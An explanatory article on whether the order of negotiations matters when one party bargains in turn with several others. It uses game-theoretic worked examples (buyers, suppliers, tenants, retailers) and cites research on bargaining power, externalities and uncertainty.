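# Does the order of negotiations matter when one party bargains with several others in turn?

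## The question and the bargaining theory it needs

In sequential bilateral bargaining, one party makes separate agreements with several others, one after another. A supplier may bargain this way with several shops, an entrepreneur with several investors, or a railway company with the owners of the land along its route. Economists study these talks with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The order of the talks matters in some of their models but not in others.

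The European Commission faced this question when it bought Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Münster and Reisinger (2026) recount in *Bargaining Power and the Optimal Sequence of Negotiations* that the Commission negotiated with each manufacturer separately, because joint talks with competing firms would have been illegal. It signed with AstraZeneca on 14 August for 300 million doses and with Johnson & Johnson on 8 October for 200 million. After further agreements with BioNTech-Pfizer and CureVac, it signed with Moderna on 25 November for 80 million. The detailed terms of the contracts are confidential, so we cannot tell from the record whether Moderna would have sold more doses, or sold them on better terms, if its turn had come in August. But a model can show what the answer would depend on. In the model, the Commission is the central party, which negotiates with all the others, and the manufacturers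 are its partners.

### One item, two buyers

A seller has one item and two possible buyers. One buyer values the item at 10 and the other at 8; the seller has no use for it. The seller negotiates with one buyer first and moves on to the other only if they fail to agree, with no chance to come back. All three people know the rules and both values, and in each negotiation the two sides split equally whatever they gain by agreeing.

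What the seller will accept in the first negotiation depends on what the second would bring, so the analysis has to start with the second. Game theorists call this backward induction. They solve the last negotiation, use that result to solve the one before it, and continue back to the first.

Suppose the seller meets the 10-buyer first. If that talk fails, only the 8-buyer remains. A sale to the 8-buyer would create a value of 8, and no value is created without one, so an equal split would set the price at 4. This 4 is the seller's fallback payoff in the first talk, the amount a party gets if the present talk fails. The 10-buyer's fallback payoff is zero. A sale to the 10-buyer is worth 10, and the 6 left after subtracting the seller's fallback payoff is the surplus of the talk. Each side takes 3 of it, so the price is 4 + 3 = 7.

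In the reverse order, the seller meets the 8-buyer first. If that talk fails, the seller will meet the 10-buyer with no other buyer left, and the two will settle at 5. The seller's fallback in the first talk is therefore 5, the surplus is 8 − 5 = 3, and each side takes 1.5. The 8-buyer gets the item for 6.5, and the seller never bargains with the 10-buyer.

| Seller's first talk | Seller gets | 10-buyer gets | 8-buyer gets | Total |
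|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the 10-buyer | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| With the 8-buyer | 6.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8 |

In the second row, the seller sells to the 8-buyer even though the 10-buyer would pay 7 to avoid losing the item. If the seller turned the 8-buyer down, the 8-buyer would be gone by the time the seller reached the 10-buyer, who would then have no reason to pay more than 5. The seller can't rely on any earlier hint of a better price unless it is backed by a binding promise. In the first talk, the seller can therefore expect only 5 from waiting, which leaves room for a deal with a buyer who values the item at 8.

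Raskovich (2006), in *Ordered Bargaining*, solved the general version of this problem with the sides reversed. A buyer chooses the order in which to visit suppliers, and a failed talk rules out any later deal with that supplier. On entering a talk, the central party's payoff is its share of the value of that deal, plus the other side's share multiplied by the payoff from moving on. With equal shares and no cost of visiting, this is half the value of the first deal plus half the fallback. The seller therefore gets 5 + 2 = 7 by starting with the higher-value buyer and 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 by starting with the other. A third buyer who values the item at 6 and comes last would add an eighth of 6 to the seller's 7. Each place further back in the order halves the weight of a partner's value, so, as Raskovich proves, the central party does best to start with the partner who would yield the most in a single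 isolated talk.

### Where the equal split comes from, and when it is unequal

The equal split has a theoretical basis. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two people who are fully rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He set out conditions that a sensible outcome should meet, without modeling the offers and refusals, and proved that only one outcome meets them. Rasmusen (2020) summarizes these conditions plainly in *Back to Bargaining Basics*. The outcome must be one that no alternative could improve on for both parties. It must also stay the same if the parties' labels are swapped, if the units that measure their satisfaction change, or if a division they would not have chosen becomes unavailable.

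The outcome that meets these conditions, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. When the seller bargains with the 10-buyer and has a fallback of 4, the product at price p is (p − 4)(10 − p). This product is 8 at a price of 6 or 8, and reaches its maximum of 9 at a price of 7. Nash observed that when the parties can pay each other in money, the rule reduces to equal money profit.

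Bargainers are seldom equally skilled. Münster and Reisinger cite Grennan's research on medical devices, in which differences in hospitals' bargaining ability account for almost 80 per cent of the variation in the prices they pay. To allow for this, economists drop Nash's assumption of equal skill and give each side a weight. If the seller's bargaining power is a, between 0 and 1, the two sides settle on the price p that maximises (p − 4) raised to the power a times (10 − p) raised to the power 1 − a. The solution is p = 4 + 6a, so the seller gets the fallback of 4 plus a fraction a of the surplus of 6. A seller with twice the weight of the 10-buyer (a = 2/3) but equal weight against the 8-buyer would therefore sell at 8 instead of 7.

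Bargaining power also affects how much the seller gains from choosing the better order. If the seller has the same power a against both buyers and a is below 0.8, starting with the 10-buyer brings in 2a² more than starting with the 8-buyer. This gain is 0.08 when a is 0.2 and 0.5 when a is one half, and it peaks at 1.28 when a is 0.8. Above 0.8, a seller who starts with the 8-buyer has a fallback of 10a, which is more than the 8-buyer can pay, so the 10-buyer gets the item in either order. The gain then shrinks as a rises and reaches zero at a = 1, where the seller collects the full 10 whichever buyer comes first.

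Many models replace the weighted split with a lottery that picks one of the two parties to make a final offer, which the other can only accept or refuse. If the seller makes the offer in the first talk with the 10-buyer, the seller asks for 10, and the buyer, who would get nothing elsewhere, accepts (game theorists assume that a person who is indifferent says yes). If the buyer makes the offer, the buyer offers 4, which is the seller's fallback. With even chances the expected price is 7, and if the seller makes the offer with probability a, it is 10a + 4(1 − a) = 4 + 6a, the same as under the weighted rule. Münster and Reisinger, who measure bargaining power by the probability of making the offer, point out this equivalence. It holds only on average, because any single talk ends at one extreme or the other, which would matter to parties who dislike risk.

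A model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982 describes haggling more realistically than a lottery does. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum until they agree, and each refusal delays agreement by a round. Suppose that, for both parties, a payment one round later is worth a fraction d of the same payment now. A party who refuses becomes the next proposer, so the present proposer must offer d times what a proposer gets. If the proposer keeps x of a sum of 1, then 1 − x = dx, and x = 1/(1 + d). The proposer keeps about 52.6 per cent at d = 0.9 and about 50.3 per cent at d = 0.99. Shorter rounds bring d closer to 1, so the advantage of proposing first shrinks towards zero.

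If one party is more patient than the other, the split stays unequal even then. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show that the split approaches the weighted Nash solution, with more weight for the more patient side. For example, someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year gets two thirds when bargaining with someone who discounts it at 10 per cent. Fear that the talks will collapse can replace impatience as the reason to settle. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, found that either motive leads to a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible.

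The effect of a fallback, however, depends on which of the two motives applies. If talks might collapse and send the seller on to the next buyer, the fallback counts in full when the parties split the gains, as in the 10-and-8 example. If the only pressure is lost time and the seller may leave at will, economists apply the outside option principle. As Abreu and Manea (2025) state it in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (where the seller can choose either buyer afresh in every round), a fallback changes the usual division only if it is worth more to the party than its usual share, and the party then gets exactly the value of the fallback. For example, a seller gains nothing by threatening to leave and collect 4 if the buyer was already going to pay 5.

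This difference matters a lot for the order of talks. Suppose the two buyers bargain under the outside option principle, still with one visit each and no return. With the 10-buyer first, the seller's fallback of 4 is below the usual half-share of 5, so the price is 5. With the 8-buyer first, the fallback of 5 is above the usual half-share of 4, so the price is again 5. The seller is now indifferent to the order, but the buyers are not, since whoever comes first still gets the item.

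The right treatment of the fallback depends on the kind of talks. The full-fallback rule fits talks with a final offer or a deadline after which the other side really leaves. The outside option principle fits better when the two parties can keep meeting for as long as they like. Raskovich assumes final offers, as do Münster and Reisinger, so the seller or buyer in their models gains from any improvement in its fallback, however small.

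### What links one deal to another

If the seller has two items instead of one and each buyer wants only one, the buyer who values an item at 10 pays 5 and the buyer who values it at 8 pays 4, in either order. The seller can sell to the second buyer whether or not the first talk succeeds, so the first sale doesn't reduce what the seller gets from the second, and the prospect of the second sale gives the seller no leverage in the first talk. Order can matter only when one deal changes what another is worth to the central party or to a partner.

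One such link is an externality, an effect of one partner's deal on another partner's payoff. Münster and Reisinger illustrate it with a supplier who sells to two retailers. If the retailers' products compete for the same customers, a large delivery to one retailer lowers the price the other can charge, and the externality is negative. If customers use the products together, like printers and ink, a large delivery to one retailer raises the price the other can charge, and the externality is positive.

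The value of one deal may also depend on which others are made. Deals are substitutes if they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, and complements if they are worth more. With a single item for sale, the two possible deals are extreme substitutes. They are worth 10 and 8 separately but only 10 together, because the seller cannot deliver the item twice. The railway's deals with landowners are complements, since a right of way over half the route is worth next to nothing until the railway secures the other half.

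Externalities often make deals substitutes or complements, but deals can be either without externalities. If a factory's costs rise steeply with output, two orders together are worth less to it than the sum of their separate values, even if neither order affects the other customer.

### Four questions in one

"Does order matter?" runs together at least four questions, and the same negotiation can give a different answer to each.

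Economists who ask this question most often mean whether the order changes the central party's payoff. In the 10-and-8 example, it changes the payoff by 0.5. *Cooperative Wi-Fi Deployment* (2016) gives a second numerical case, in which a mobile operator bargains in turn with the owners of two venues over installing wireless networks. Swapping the owners' places in the order raises the operator's payoff from 0.875 to 1.

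The order may matter far more to the partners than to the seller. The 10-buyer gets 3 by coming first and nothing by coming second, a difference six times the seller's. Under the outside option principle, the order makes no difference to the seller, but the 10-buyer's place in the queue is worth 5 to that buyer.

When quantities are negotiable, the order of negotiations may also change the size of the deals, even with the same partners. This effect cannot arise in the example because the item is indivisible. But the Commission's contracts fixed numbers of doses, and a supplier and a retailer agree on a quantity as well as a price.

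Finally, order may decide who gets a deal at all. In the example, the total falls from 10 to 8 when the item goes to the buyer who values it less. A seller free to choose the order would avoid that outcome here, but the best order for the seller does not always produce the largest total. Suppose that visiting the 10-buyer costs the seller 1.5 and visiting the 8-buyer costs nothing. Starting with the 10-buyer now leaves the seller 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. Starting with the 8-buyer lowers the fallback to 3.5 but still brings a price of 5.75, so the seller prefers it. The item then goes to the 8-buyer for a total of 8, although a sale to the 10-buyer would have produced 8.5 after the cost of the visit. Raskovich attributes inefficiencies of this kind to the central party bearing the whole cost of a visit but keeping only part of the value it creates.

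## The case that order makes no difference to the central party

In the 10-and-8 example, the seller had one item, so it could sell to only one buyer. Often, though, the central party can make every deal it negotiates, and each deal adds something to the others. In such cases, there is a simple argument that the central party gets the same payoff in every order.

### The derivation

A shop negotiates with two suppliers, B and C, over whether to stock their products. In each negotiation, the shop either takes the product for a fixed payment or does without it. Stocking only B's product is worth vB to the shop, stocking only C's is worth vC, and stocking both is worth V, which is at least as much as either alone. The suppliers have no costs, and neither cares whether the shop stocks the other's product. Supplier B has bargaining power β, so it expects to get a fraction β of the surplus from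 its negotiation and leave the shop 1 − β, and likewise for C and γ. The shop and both suppliers know all these values.

Suppose the shop meets B first and C second. Backward induction starts with the talks with C. If the shop has already signed with B, C's product adds V − vB, and the shop keeps (1 − γ)(V − vB). If the talks with B failed, C's product is worth vC on its own, and the shop keeps (1 − γ)vC, which is its fallback payoff when it bargains with B.

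An agreement with B brings the shop and B, taken together, the value vB plus whatever the shop will later keep from its deal with C. The sum is vB + (1 − γ)(V − vB), or (1 − γ)V + γvB. The shop gets its fallback plus a fraction 1 − β of the surplus over that fallback. In other words, it gets a weighted average, with weight 1 − β on the value of agreeing and weight β on the fallback:

(1 − β)[(1 − γ)V + γvB] + β(1 − γ)vC

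= (1 − β)(1 − γ)V + γ(1 − β)vB + β(1 − γ)vC

Swapping B with C and β with γ throughout gives the shop's payoff when it meets C first. The term in V does not change and the other two terms swap positions, so the sum is the same.

For example, suppose B's product is worth 80 alone, C's is worth 40 alone, and the two together are worth 100. B is a tough bargainer, with a bargaining power of 0.8, and C's is 0.5.

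| Order | Shop's fallback in its first talk | Shop's share of the surplus in that talk | Shop's total | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, then C | 20 | 14 | 34 | 56 | 10 |
| C, then B | 16 | 18 | 34 | 48 | 18 |

The shop has a better fallback if it starts with B, because it would keep 20 of the 40 in value from a deal with C, while it would keep only 16 of the 80 from a deal with B. But starting with B also means splitting the larger surplus with the supplier who takes four fifths of it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

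They cancel for any numbers because each talk replaces the shop's prospects with an average of two cases, one with that supplier's product and one without it. The order of averaging does not matter, just as the average of a table is the same whether one averages across the rows or the columns first. The argument therefore works for any number of suppliers, provided an extra product never lowers the total. With two suppliers and equal power on all sides, the shop gets the plain average of four values: zero, vB, vC and V.

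Economists have found in several settings that the order makes no difference to the central party. *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities* (Münster and Reisinger, 2026) proves this for yes-or-no deals with two partners who differ only in bargaining power. The result also holds if the suppliers can earn something elsewhere. If B has another customer who would pay 10, one subtracts 10 from both vB and V, and the same formula applies.

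Krasteva and Yildirim (2015), in *Information Acquisition and Strategic Sequencing in Bilateral Trading*, list further cases. Marshall and Merlo studied a union that bargains with several firms, and found that the union is indifferent to the order if it negotiates each contract afresh, rather than using the first contract as its offer in the second negotiation ("pattern bargaining"). Li studied bargaining over complementary goods with no time limit, and found that any order can arise in equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing only their own behavior. Moresi, Salop and Sarafidis (2008), in *A Model of Ordered Bargaining with Applications*, proved a similar indeterminacy in a fairly general model. Where these results hold, bargaining theory alone is not enough to predict which partner the central party will approach first.

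### What the partners gain or lose

In both rows of the table, the three parties share a total of 100. The shop gets 34 either way, so changing the order can only move money from one supplier to the other. Here it moves 8, and in general a supplier gets βγ(vB + vC − V) more by negotiating first than by negotiating second. This amount is positive if the deals are substitutes and negative if they are complements.

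Two cases with equal bargaining power and identical suppliers isolate the effect of a supplier's place in the order. Suppose first that the suppliers sell rival brands of coffee, worth 80 each to the shop on their own and 100 together. Once the shop has signed with one supplier, the other brand adds only 20, so the shop and the second supplier get 10 each. If the first talk had failed, the shop would have got 40 from dealing with the second supplier. An agreement in the first talk is worth 80 + 10 = 90 to the shop and the first supplier together, which is 50 more than that fallback. They split the 50 equally, so the first supplier gets 25 and the shop gets 40 + 25 = 65.

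Now suppose that the suppliers sell a printer and its ink, which are worth 30 each to the shop separately and 100 together. If the shop has agreed with the first supplier, the second product adds 70, which the shop and the second supplier split equally, taking 35 each. If the first talk fails, the second product is worth only 30, so the shop's fallback is 15. An agreement in the first talk is worth 65 to the shop and the first supplier, 30 from the first product plus the shop's 35 from the second talk. The surplus over the fallback is again 50, so the first supplier gets 25 and the shop gets 40.

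| Values: one alone, the other alone, both | First supplier gets | Second supplier gets | Shop gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 100 (substitutes) | 25 | 10 | 65 |
| 30, 30, 100 (complements) | 25 | 35 | 40 |

When the shop signs with the first coffee supplier, the amount that the other brand can add falls from 80 to 20. The shop and the second supplier each bear half of that loss of 60. The shop and the first supplier can therefore ignore 30 of the loss their agreement causes, and the first supplier profits from this. In the printer and ink example, the first agreement raises the amount that the other product can add from 30 to 70, and the second supplier collects half of the increase without paying for any of it.

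Reme and Sørgard (2016), in *Sequential Negotiations*, prove that a retailer bargaining with two suppliers in turn is indifferent to the order. Each supplier, however, prefers to negotiate first if the two are substitutes in producing the joint surplus and second if they are complements.

The value of going first rather than second depends on both suppliers' bargaining power, since the formula multiplies β by γ. If C has no power, B gets the same payment in either place. C will earn nothing from its own deal whatever the shop and B have agreed, so the shop and B cannot pass a loss on to it. If both coffee suppliers had a power of 0.9, going first rather than second would be worth 48.6 to either of them, compared with 15 when all parties are equally strong.

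With two partners, both always prefer the same place in the order. This need not hold with more partners. In *Cooperative Wi-Fi Deployment*, when the venues are identical, an owner never gets less than one who bargains later, regardless of the number of venues. When the venues differ, the paper gives an example in which bargaining earlier is not always better.

### When nobody is sure what a single deal is worth

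The derivation assumes that everyone knows all three values. Krasteva and Yildirim dropped this assumption in *Payoff Uncertainty, Bargaining Power, and the Strategic Sequencing of Bilateral Negotiations* (2011; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2012). In their model, a buyer wants two complementary objects from two sellers, and the value to the buyer of owning only one is uncertain. They found that the order matters to the buyer only when equilibrium trade can be inefficient, meaning that the parties may miss a deal that would have created value.

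A 2015 model by the same authors has a similar setting and shows how uncertainty can prevent a worthwhile deal. A buyer wants two neighboring plots of land for a project worth 100. Suppose that each plot on its own would be worth nothing with probability 0.6 and 50 with probability 0.4. The buyer finds out which on meeting the plot's owner, but the owners never do. Each owner names a price that the buyer must accept or refuse on the spot. The second owner knows whether the buyer has bought the first plot, but not at what price.

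A buyer would pay up to 100 for the second plot if the first is useless on its own, but only another 50 if the first is worth 50 on its own, and the second owner cannot tell which kind of buyer this is. If the second owner always asked 100, buyers for whom the first plot is useless on its own would foresee this and refuse to pay anything for it. Only buyers willing to pay no more than 50 for the second plot would then reach the second owner, and they would reject the price of 100. If the second owner always asked 50, every buyer would take the first plot, and since most of them would pay 100 for the second, the owner would do better to raise the price.

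In the only stable outcome, both owners vary their prices unpredictably. After a first purchase, the second owner asks 100 with probability 0.6 and 50 otherwise. The first owner asks 20 with probability two thirds and 50 otherwise.

Either negotiation can now fail. A buyer who finds the first plot useless on its own refuses to pay 50 for it, and a buyer who already has a plot worth 50 refuses to pay 100 for the other. The buyer gets both plots only 56 per cent of the time, and the three people together get 72 on average instead of 100. Some buyers lose money. Someone who pays 20 for a useless plot and then has to pay 100 for the other has spent 120 on a project worth 100. The second owner can take advantage of the fact that the buyer cannot get the first payment back, a problem economists call hold-up.

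The buyer gets 8 on average. Krasteva and Yildirim point out that the buyer would get nothing in either order if the value of each single plot were common knowledge. The formula gives the same result, since β and γ are both 1 when the owners name their prices.

A buyer who learns the single-plot values before meeting the owners has a reason to care about the order. Owning a plot worth 50 lets the buyer refuse an excessive price for the other, so an informed buyer tends to start with the more valuable plot. But the owners expect this. With the probabilities above, the first owner infers that their plot is probably worth 50 to the buyer and always asks 50. The second owner also always asks 50, so the buyer's payoff falls from 8 to zero. When a single plot is useless with probability 0.8, learning the values instead raises the buyer's payoff from 2 to about 6.5 (before any cost of finding out),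 because the first owner lowers the average price to attract a buyer who fears hold-up.

The owners in this example are equally strong. In the earlier study, Krasteva and Yildirim found that the buyer begins with the weaker seller when the sellers' bargaining powers are far enough apart, and with the stronger seller when both are strong. Neither choice lowers the total surplus, and either can raise it.

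A buyer has good reason to start with a weak seller, because already owning one object gives the buyer something to fall back on in the harder negotiation. This is the 2015 paper's explanation for why an uninformed buyer starts with a seller to whom the buyer can name the price. When both sellers are strong, hold-up in the last negotiation is probably the greater danger, which would explain why the buyer leaves the less powerful seller until last. Uncertainty about values gives the buyer a preference over the order only if it also puts worthwhile deals at risk.

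### The assumptions behind the result

The result that order makes no difference to the central party depends on six assumptions. The first is that each deal is yes-or-no, which rules out bargaining over quantities, where the order can change how much the parties trade. The second is that there are no externalities, which rules out partners who compete with or benefit each other, such as two retailers in the same town.

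The third assumption is that both deals are always worth making, whichever comes first. This rules out the 10-and-8 example. If the seller sells to the 10-buyer first, the two talks together produce 10, and the formula gives (10 + 10 + 8)/4 = 7. If the seller sells to the 8-buyer first, the item is gone and the talks produce only 8. Putting 8 in place of V gives (8 + 10 + 8)/4 = 6.5. These are the two payoffs found earlier, so the difference of 0.5 comes entirely from the smaller total in the second order. All-or-nothing purchases, where a single deal is worthless, do meet the assumption; they are the extreme case of complements.

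Fourth, deals are binding and cannot be reopened, and the payment agreed in one talk does not depend on what happens in the next. In the coffee example, the first supplier could lose part of its 25 if the shop could renegotiate after signing with the rival. The first brand would then add only 20 to what the shop already had, and an equal split would give its supplier 10. Münster and Reisinger defend the assumption by arguing that time pressure or legal costs often prevent renegotiation.

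Payments that depend on the later deal can overturn the result even if nobody reopens an earlier deal. In the example of the shop with the tough supplier B (values of 80, 40 and 100, and powers of 0.8 and 0.5), suppose that the shop and its first supplier can agree on an extra payment to that supplier if the shop also stocks the other product. If they set this payment equal to everything the other product adds, the second supplier has no surplus to bargain over, and the first pair shares the full 100. The shop then gets 36 by starting with B and 58 by starting with C, because it does better sharing the 100 with the weaker supplier.

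Marx and Shaffer (2007), in *Rent shifting and the order of negotiations*, reach the same conclusion for cases where it is efficient for the buyer to buy from both sellers. They find that, other things being equal, the buyer prefers to start with the seller who has less bargaining power or who offers a smaller surplus alone, whether or not the parties can use penalty clauses. Krasteva and Yildirim attribute this preference to contracts with contingent prices, which the derivation excludes.

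The fifth assumption is that each partner gets one chance, with a final offer. In open-ended talks, the outside option principle would instead give the shop either half of what an agreement brings the pair or its fallback, whichever is larger. If the values stay at 80, 40 and 100 but all parties are equally strong, the shop gets 55 in either order with final offers. In open-ended talks, it gets 45 by starting with B, which is half of the pair's 90 and more than its fallback of 20. If it starts with C, it gets its fallback of 40, because half of the pair's 70 is only 35. The shop now does better to start with the more valuable product. In the 10-and-8 example, the same principle had the opposite effect and made the seller indifferent to the order.

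More elaborate models can also have more than one possible outcome. In *Bargaining order in multilateral bargaining with imperfect compliments*, Maurya (2018) asks whether a buyer prefers to start with the more valuable of two objects, and finds several equilibria in a narrow range of cases where the players are patient and the objects are strong complements.

Finally, the partners know the order, and the second one knows whether the first talk succeeded. In the coffee example, the second supplier can bargain over the right amount only if it knows whether its brand adds 20 or 80. This assumption rules out a shop that hides its earlier purchases from the supplier. Krasteva and Yildirim examined this possibility in another paper, *On the role of confidentiality and deadlines in bilateral negotiations*, and found that a buyer never does worse with private talks and sometimes does better, because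 the sellers are unsure what it has already bought.

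## The case that order changes the size of the deals and the total gained

The shop in the last section was indifferent to the order because its suppliers did not affect each other and it could only accept or reject each product. Münster and Reisinger drop both conditions. Their central party makes a binding deal with each of two partners, who are alike except in bargaining power. Each deal fixes a payment and a decision, which can be a yes or no or a quantity. When one partner's deal affects the other, the order can change the central party's payoff even if both partners sign whichever goes first. If quantities are negotiable, the order can also change how much the parties trade and how much they gain in total.

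### Yes-or-no deals between neighbors

A landlord has two empty units in a building and negotiates with two shops in turn. Each shop would earn 100 if it moved in alone and 125 if both moved in, because they attract customers for each other. The landlord has no costs, and a shop that stays out earns nothing. The strong shop makes the final offer in its negotiation with probability 0.8, and the weak shop does so with probability 0.2.

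Suppose the landlord meets the strong shop first. With probability 0.2, the landlord makes the offer and can charge 125, because the strong shop expects the weak one to move in next. The landlord then expects another 0.8 × 125 = 100 from the weak shop, or 225 in all. With probability 0.8, the strong shop makes the offer and leaves the landlord with only what it would expect if the talks failed. That is 0.8 × 100 = 80, since a weak shop that has seen the first talks fail expects to be alone in the building. On average, the landlord gets 0.2 × 225 + 0.8 × 80 = 109.

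If the landlord meets the weak shop first, it makes the first offer with probability 0.8. It then collects 125 from the weak shop and expects 0.2 × 125 = 25 from the strong shop, for a total of 150. Otherwise it gets a fallback of 0.2 × 100 = 20. The average is 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 20 = 124, which is 15 more than if it met the strong shop first.

| Each shop's earnings beside the other | First talk | Landlord gets | Strong shop gets | Weak shop gets |
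|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Strong shop | 109 | 116 | 25 |
| 125 | Weak shop | 124 | 100 | 26 |
| 100 | Strong shop | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 | Weak shop | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 75 | Strong shop | 91 | 44 | 15 |
| 75 | Weak shop | 76 | 60 | 14 |

The middle rows repeat the indifference result. In the last two rows the shops compete for customers, and the landlord does better to start with the strong one. Münster and Reisinger prove that the landlord's gain from starting with the strong shop is always

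(β − γ)(uB(1, 0) − uB(1, 1)),

where β and γ are the bargaining powers of the strong and the weak shop, uB(1, 0) is what a shop earns alone and uB(1, 1) is what it earns beside the other. With the numbers above, this is 0.6 × (100 − 125) = −15 for shops that help each other and 0.6 × (100 − 75) = 15 for rivals.

Münster and Reisinger call the cause the anticipated-externality effect. A landlord who makes the first offer charges a rent that reflects the future neighbor, but one who receives the first offer gets only the fallback, which depends on what the other shop would earn alone. A landlord who starts with the weak shop is more likely to make the first offer, and therefore to collect the benefit of the neighbor or, if the shops are rivals, bear the harm.

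The formula assumes that a shop outside the building is unaffected by the shop inside. A shop that could open across the street and benefit from the same customers would have less reason to pay for a unit. The landlord's gain from starting with the weak shop then depends on how much more a neighbor adds inside the building than outside. If a neighbor adds 25 inside and 10 outside, the gain falls from 15 to 9. If it still adds 25 inside but 40 outside, the landlord prefers to start with the strong shop, even though the externality is positive.

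The two partners may also affect each other unequally. Suppose a cinema would bring a café 40 in extra earnings, while the café would bring the cinema only 10. If all parties are equally strong, the landlord gets 7.5 more by starting with the café, which benefits more. The landlord collects the first partner's benefit whenever it makes the first offer, which happens half the time. It collects the second partner's benefit only if it makes both offers, which happens a quarter of the time.

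Unequal power can outweigh this. In general, starting with B instead of C gains the landlord (1 − β)γ times the benefit B gets from C's presence, minus β(1 − γ) times the benefit C gets from B's. If the café has a power of 0.8 and the cinema 0.2, the landlord prefers to start with the café only if the café's benefit is more than 16 times the cinema's. What each would earn alone does not affect the comparison.

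### When the parties also negotiate quantities

In the landlord's case, the order changes only how the money is divided, because both shops sign either way. But order can also change the deals themselves. To show how, let b be the size of the deal with the strong partner, B, and c the size of the deal with the weak partner, C, where zero means no deal. The functions uA, uB and uC give what the central party (A), B and C each get from a pair of deals before any payments.

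Suppose that B comes first. By the time the central party meets C, b is fixed. Since the two can divide any gain through the payment, they choose the c that makes uA(b, c) + uC(b, c) as large as possible, whoever makes the offer. Call this choice r(b). If the talk with B fails, b is zero, and the central party's fallback payoff is

F = (1 − γ) × the largest possible value of uA(0, c) + uC(0, c).

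If the central party and B agree on b, the two of them can together expect

J(b) = uB(b, r(b)) + (1 − γ)[uA(b, r(b)) + uC(b, r(b))] + γuA(b, 0).

The first term is what B gets from both deals. The second covers the case where the central party makes the offer to C and takes everything their deal brings. The third covers the case where C makes the offer and leaves the central party no better off than without a second deal. The central party and B choose the b that maximises J(b), and the central party's expected payoff is (1 − β)J(b) + βF.

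These choices can fail to produce the largest total for two reasons. The central party and C ignore how c affects B, whose contract is already signed. And when the central party and B negotiate first, they count only the part of the second deal's value that the central party expects to keep. Münster and Reisinger call this second problem the partial-surplus effect, and it is the one that depends on the order.

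### Why the total is larger with the stronger partner first

Let T(b) be the total that all three parties get when the first deal is b and the second is r(b). J(b) can then be rewritten as

J(b) = (1 − γ)T(b) + γ[uA(b, 0) + uB(b, r(b))].

The first pair therefore maximises a weighted average in which the total has weight 1 − γ. As C's power, γ, rises, the total counts for less in the first negotiation, so the resulting total falls or stays the same. B's power, β, does not appear in J(b), so it affects how the first pair splits the money but not the size of either deal.

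The total thus depends only on the bargaining power of the partner who bargains last. In the reverse order, the same reasoning applies with β in place of γ. Because the partners are otherwise alike, the total is at least as large when the weaker partner bargains last, whether externalities are positive or negative. It is strictly larger if the size of the first deal differs between the two orders.

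An example with one supplier and two retailers shows the size of the effect. The supplier produces at no cost. The retailers' products complement each other, like printers and ink, so each retailer's price is 1 minus its own quantity plus half the other's. The strong retailer has bargaining power of 0.9 and the weak one 0.2.

If the strong retailer comes first and takes b, the best quantity for the weak one is 0.5 + 0.25b. The weak retailer earns the square of that quantity, and the supplier expects to keep 80 per cent of it. Putting this into the equation gives J(b) = 0.2 + 1.45b − 0.825b², which is largest at b = 0.879. If the weak retailer comes first and takes c, the supplier expects to keep only 10 per cent of what the strong retailer earns later. The equation then gives 0.025 + 1.275c − 0.869c², which is largest at c = 0.734.

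| First talk | Strong retailer's quantity | Weak retailer's quantity | Total | Supplier gets | Strong retailer gets | Weak retailer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong retailer | 0.879 | 0.720 | 0.941 | 0.264 | 0.573 | 0.104 |
| Weak retailer | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.913 | 0.399 | 0.420 | 0.094 |

The best possible total is 1, reached when each retailer receives a quantity of 1. Both orders fall short because a larger delivery to one retailer raises the other's earnings, and no pair counts that benefit in full. Most of the shortfall does not depend on the order. Even if the last retailer had no power, the total would be only 0.942, because the second pair would still ignore its effect on the first retailer. If the last retailer had all the power, the total would be 0.907. In this market, the order can therefore change the total by at most about 3.5 per cent of its best possible value.

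### The order the central party chooses

The supplier prefers to start with the weak retailer, even though the total gained is smaller in this order. The supplier's share rises from 28 to 44 per cent, for the same reason that the landlord starts with the weak shop when the shops help each other. This order fits practitioners' advice to win over the easy parties first, but it leaves both retailers worse off.

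When the products are rivals, the supplier gains more from the order that produces the larger total. Suppose each retailer's price is now 1 minus its own quantity minus half the other's quantity. Starting with the strong retailer gives the supplier 0.209 and the three parties together 0.326, out of a possible 0.333. Starting with the weak retailer gives the supplier 0.146 and the three parties together 0.317. The strong retailer also prefers the opposite order to the supplier's here, because it gets 0.083 by going first and 0.141 by going last.

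Münster and Reisinger prove that with negative externalities, or with none, the central party never does better by starting with the weaker partner. If the strong retailer went first and took the same quantity that the weak one would have taken in that position, the supplier would gain β − γ times the difference between the most a retailer can earn alone and what the first retailer earns beside a rival. In the example these amounts are 0.250 and 0.161, so the gain is 0.7 × 0.089, or about 0.063. A rival cannot raise a retailer's earnings, so this gain cannot be negative. If the supplier and the strong retailer then agree on a quantity that suits them better, that can only add to the supplier's payoff.

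Most of the 0.089 difference is the harm done by the rival. The remaining 0.007 arises because the quantity that suits two rivals is not the best for a lone retailer. Münster and Reisinger (2021), in an earlier version of *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, treated this as a separate "outside-option effect".

With positive externalities, the two effects oppose each other. If the externalities are small and nothing else links the deals, the anticipated-externality effect is always the larger. Suppose that in the example each unit sold by one retailer raises the other's price by 0.1 instead of 0.5. By starting with the weak retailer, the supplier then gains 0.019, while the three parties together lose only 0.0005. The loss is small because the first quantity would already be at its best level without externalities, and a small move away from a maximum lowers the total very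 little. The benefit that the supplier collects from the first retailer, by contrast, grows in proportion to the externality.

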